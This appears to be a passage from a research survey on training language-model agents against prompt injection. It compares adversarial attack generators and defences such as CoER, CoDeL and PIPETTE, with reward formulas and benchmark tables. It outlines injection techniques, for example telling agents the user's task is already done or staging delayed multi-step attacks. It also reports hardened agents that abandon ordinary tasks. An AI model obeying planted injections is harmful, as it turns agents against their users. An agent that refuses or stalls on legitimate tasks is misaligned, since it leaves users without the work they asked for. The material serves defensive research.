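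Attack models that learn also find mistakes in the graders. One rule in these experiments forbade certain symbols, and the attack model asked for a reply in a language whose ordinary characters the checking program counted as violations. Wallace and colleagues describe such ambiguous cases as a common trick. Training then penalizes the model for a reasonable response, so even a grader that ignores arguments has to judge responses correctly for every message an attacker might send.

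GPT-5.6 trained on GPT-Red's attacks. In scenarios that neither had trained on, GPT-Red then succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that people had written for a 2025 competition in those scenarios (the grader wrongly counted one as a success), but those people had not adapted their attacks to GPT-5.6. On harder tests, which included GPT-Red's strongest attacks and a whole domain left out of training, GPT-5.6's success rate ranged from just over 50% to 89%. Some of the failures were grading errors or ambiguous cases, and real products have further protections outside the model.

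### Attacks that develop during a task

An attacker who controls several emails or pages can change the later ones after seeing how the agent reacts. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model against attacks of this kind in three stages:

1. An attack model learns to imitate successful attacks by stronger models.
2. The attack model and the defending model train against each other with reinforcement learning. Each also faces saved earlier versions of its opponent, so that the defending model keeps practising against old attacks.
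3. The saved attack models attack two stronger models, called teachers. The defending model then learns to imitate the teachers' runs, but only those in which the teacher finished the task and resisted every injection.

In the second stage, the defending model earns 1 for finishing the task safely, −0.2 for failing to finish and −1 for carrying out the injection. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability $h$, and the model otherwise finishes the task. Its average reward for continuing is then $(1-h) - h = 1-2h$, which is higher than the −0.2 for giving up as long as $h$ is below 60%.

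The results against an adaptive attack model, averaged over three test runs, were:

| Training | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks finished safely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Reinforcement learning against prewritten attacks | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| Against a learning attacker | 28.1% | 52.9% |
| Against a learning attacker and saved versions | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| All three stages | 0.2% | 76.2% |

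Training against an attacker that also learns accounts for little of the improvement. Replacing prewritten attacks with this attacker and its saved versions lowered the attack success rate by about 5 points, while imitating the teachers eliminated nearly all the remaining successful attacks. Attacks on one of the teachers, GLM-5.2, succeeded only 0.4% of the time, so the smaller model was partly copying resistance that a stronger model already had.

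The learning attacker was more useful as a source of examples. In a separate comparison, Zhang and colleagues skipped the contest and had the untrained model imitate the teachers directly. Attacks succeeded 15.0% of the time when the teachers had faced prewritten attacks and 6.0% when they had faced learned ones. With the contest included, the rates fell to 9.0% and 0.25%, respectively.

CoDeL, Yang and colleagues' method, focuses on the delayed attacks that got past earlier defences. A search program tries different places, methods and wordings for an injection, favouring attacks that succeed, especially those that take many steps to show their effect. The defending model trains on the results, and the search then restarts from the attacks that still work. On AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, this reduced the rate of successful attacks on a 7-billion-parameter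 Qwen model from 36.4% to 4.2%. When the attacks stayed fixed during training, the rate was 9.7%. The model learned to resist the fixed attacks within about three rounds and improved little after that.

### When more attacks gave a weaker defence

He and colleagues tested whether the number of working injections an attack tool finds is a good way to judge it. They used two published tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which both use GRPO to train a language model to write injections, with a reward of 1 for each injection that works. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

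They trained Qwen3-4B and the Llama model on each collection, with either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. They then tested the trained models on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, which they had not used in training, with three new attacks. One attack was prewritten, and the other two kept revising an injection for up to about 250 attempts. The table gives the number of tasks on which the most effective attack succeeded. The last column is for their own attack tool, which is part of PIPETTE.

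| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama, supervised | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. In the first row, the worst-case attack success rate was 47.5% for PISmith and 27.5% for RL-Hammer. But the other three rows differ by only one or two tasks, and in one of them PISmith produced the stronger defence. The 40 tasks are unusually hard, because He and colleagues chose ones where prewritten attacks had already worked on the untrained Qwen3-4B. The experiment is good evidence that finding more attacks doesn't guarantee a better defence, but weaker evidence that it makes the defence worse.

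He et al. attribute this to the tools reusing a few techniques. Once a tool finds a technique that works, such as convincing agents that the user's task is already finished, it can earn reward on task after task by repeating it. Both tools encourage variety, but they measure it by wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their tool satisfied this measure by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. The resulting collection of attacks resembles the earlier example in which 95% used technique A.

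To test the explanation, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful injection worked. They reduced the descriptions to 32 basic techniques, and another model scored from 0 to 1 how well the techniques explained a set of unfamiliar attacks. For Qwen3-4B, the score for RL-Hammer's collection levelled off near 0.20 early in training, PISmith's stagnated or fell as its collection grew, and PIPETTE's reached about 0.60.

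PIPETTE's attack tool gets an additional reward for new techniques:

$$r_{\text{new}} = H\,(1-E)$$

$H$ is 1 if the injection works, and $E$ measures how well known techniques explain the injection. A working injection that is mostly familiar, with $E = 0.9$, gets a reward of 0.1, while one with $E = 0.2$ gets 0.8. The program updates its list of known techniques every 25 training steps, so a technique stops earning this reward once it is on the list.

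PIPETTE's collection was also the largest, with 8,299 injections for Qwen3-4B, and it produced the best defence in every row, so a large collection is not harmful in itself. The tools differ in sampling method as well as variety, and nobody has checked the scoring model against human judgement, so He and colleagues don't claim that variety explains the whole difference. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* concludes that companies buying AI agents should ask how many distinct techniques the testing covered.

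### PIPETTE's training and its results

During training on the attacks, PIPETTE also requires the agent to write down, before each action, whether the latest text contains an instruction and whether the planned action serves the user's request. A judge rewards the agent for doing both.

A further reward applies to single tokens, which ordinary GRPO doesn't grade separately. The trainers know exactly what text they planted, which lets them compare two probabilities for each token $y$ that the agent wrote:

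$$r_{\text{token}} = \log\frac{\pi(y \mid \text{told to ignore the planted text})}{\pi(y \mid \text{told to follow it})}$$

Suppose the agent writes the outside address for the contracts. If that token would have a probability of 2% under the instruction to ignore and 40% under the instruction to follow, the log of their ratio is $\log 0.05 \approx -3$. PIPETTE subtracts the batch average, limits the result to between −2 and 2, and multiplies it by 0.1. If the batch average is zero, this token's advantage drops by 0.2, while the advantages of neutral tokens in the same rollout barely change.

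The table shows how many of the 40 tasks each search attack succeeded on. SecOPD, one of the rival defences, trains the agent towards the predictions it would make if the planted text weren't there.

| Model | Defence | Tree search | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | None | 3 | 7 |
| | Meta-SecAlign | 1 | 5 |
| | PIPETTE | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 16 | 28 |
| | SecOPD | 6 | 12 |
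| | PIPETTE | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Its own instruction hierarchy | 20 | 37 |
| | PIPETTE | 2 | 4 |

These are large improvements, especially for the two bigger models, but the attacks were fairly weak. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote them, with about 250 attempts per task. He and colleagues say they assume an attacker who knows how the defence works, yet the prompts for the attacking model contained nothing specific to PIPETTE. The training tasks also share some tools with the test, and some planted instructions have similar goals, such as transferring money. PIPETTE collects all its attacks against the untrained model, so it can't find weaknesses that the training creates.

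### Tasks that hardened agents leave unfinished

An agent that does nothing would have a perfect record against injections. He and colleagues therefore also measured how many of 97 ordinary tasks, with no attack present, each agent completed:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 40.2% |
| Supervised, RL-Hammer's attacks | 49.5% | 15.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, RL-Hammer's attacks | 54.6% | 29.9% |
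| Supervised, PIPETTE's attacks | 58.8% | 29.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, PIPETTE's attacks | 59.8% | 35.1% |
| Full PIPETTE | 64.9% | 41.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning scored better than reinforcement learning on resistance, but it reduced task completion more. After supervised training on RL-Hammer's attacks, the Llama model finished only 15 of the 97 tasks, so it may resist injections partly because it does so little. Full PIPETTE did not reduce task completion, and its small gains of three tasks and one task could be chance.

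The reward $T(1-H)$ doesn't favour giving up, since an abandoned task scores 0 and any chance of safe success is worth more. But an agent that obeys the injection also scores 0, so the reward doesn't distinguish between the two mistakes. CoDeL scores resistance to the injection and progress on the task separately at each step. The agent gets 2 for refusing the planted instruction and −8 for obeying it, plus 1.2 for advancing the user's task or −2.5 for wasting the step. An agent that refuses the injection and then wastes the step therefore scores −0.5, while one that refuses and advances the task scores 3.2. When Yang and colleagues removed the progress score, the share of tasks the agent completed safely under attack fell from 83.1% to 49.2%.

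The penalty of 8 probably matters less than it seems to. CoDeL divides each part of the reward by its standard deviation within the group, which cancels the penalty's size if every rollout either refuses or obeys. The size matters only in groups that also contain unclear cases, which score −0.5.

Detectors outside the model can interfere with an agent's tasks more than training does. PromptGuard discards any text it flags as suspicious, including information the agent needs. Under one type of attack on Qwen3-4B, PromptGuard let through 0.2% of injections, compared with 1.4% for PIPETTE. But the agent using PromptGuard finished 16.2% of its tasks, compared with 58.1% for PIPETTE.

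Completion rates under attack can also make a weak defence look better than it is, because an agent may complete both the user's task and the attacker's. On Qwen3.6-27B under genetic search, SecOPD's agent completed 92.5% of the users' tasks, but attacks succeeded on 30% of tasks. PIPETTE's agent completed 90%, and attacks succeeded on 5%. These figures imply that SecOPD's agent completed between 62.5% and 70% of the tasks without the attack succeeding, and PIPETTE's between 85% and 90%.

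### Resistance to unfamiliar attackers

Every method with suitable tests resisted some attacks that it hadn't trained on, but did worse as the attacks became harder or less familiar:

| Defence | Easier or more familiar attacks | Harder or less familiar attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign on Llama | 0.8% (prewritten) | 12.5% (genetic search, vulnerable tasks) |
| PIPETTE on GPT-OSS-20B | 2.2% (prewritten) | 10% (genetic search, vulnerable tasks) |
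| CoDeL | 4.2% (AgentDojo) | 8.1% and 12.4% (two sets of adaptive attacks) |
| CoER | 0.2% (attack model from its own training) | 14.1% (attacks by GPT-5.4) |

Most of these comparisons change several things at once. A search with 250 attempts would succeed more often than a single prewritten attack even if its techniques were familiar, and the vulnerable tasks are harder for any defence.

CoER allows a clearer comparison because Zhang and colleagues tested the same two versions of their agent against their own attack model and on AgentLAB, a separate benchmark where GPT-5.4 wrote the attacks. Imitating the teachers reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 0.2% against their own attack model, but only from 15.8% to 14.1% on AgentLAB. Most of the protection on AgentLAB came from the earlier contest between the two models, which reduced the rate from 37.4% to 15.8%. The contest's benefit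 therefore carried over much better than its modest results against CoER's own attack model suggest.

CoER's attack model started from the same base model as the agent it attacked, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers from other model families could find weaknesses it misses. They also trained a new attacker against the finished agent, and it succeeded in at most 0.6% of eligible attempts. But that attacker started from one of CoER's saved versions, so its low success rate is little evidence of what an outsider could do. When four saved attack models had two attempts each, at least one attempt succeeded on 5% of the tasks. This test is closer to the conditions an agent faces when many people can attack it.
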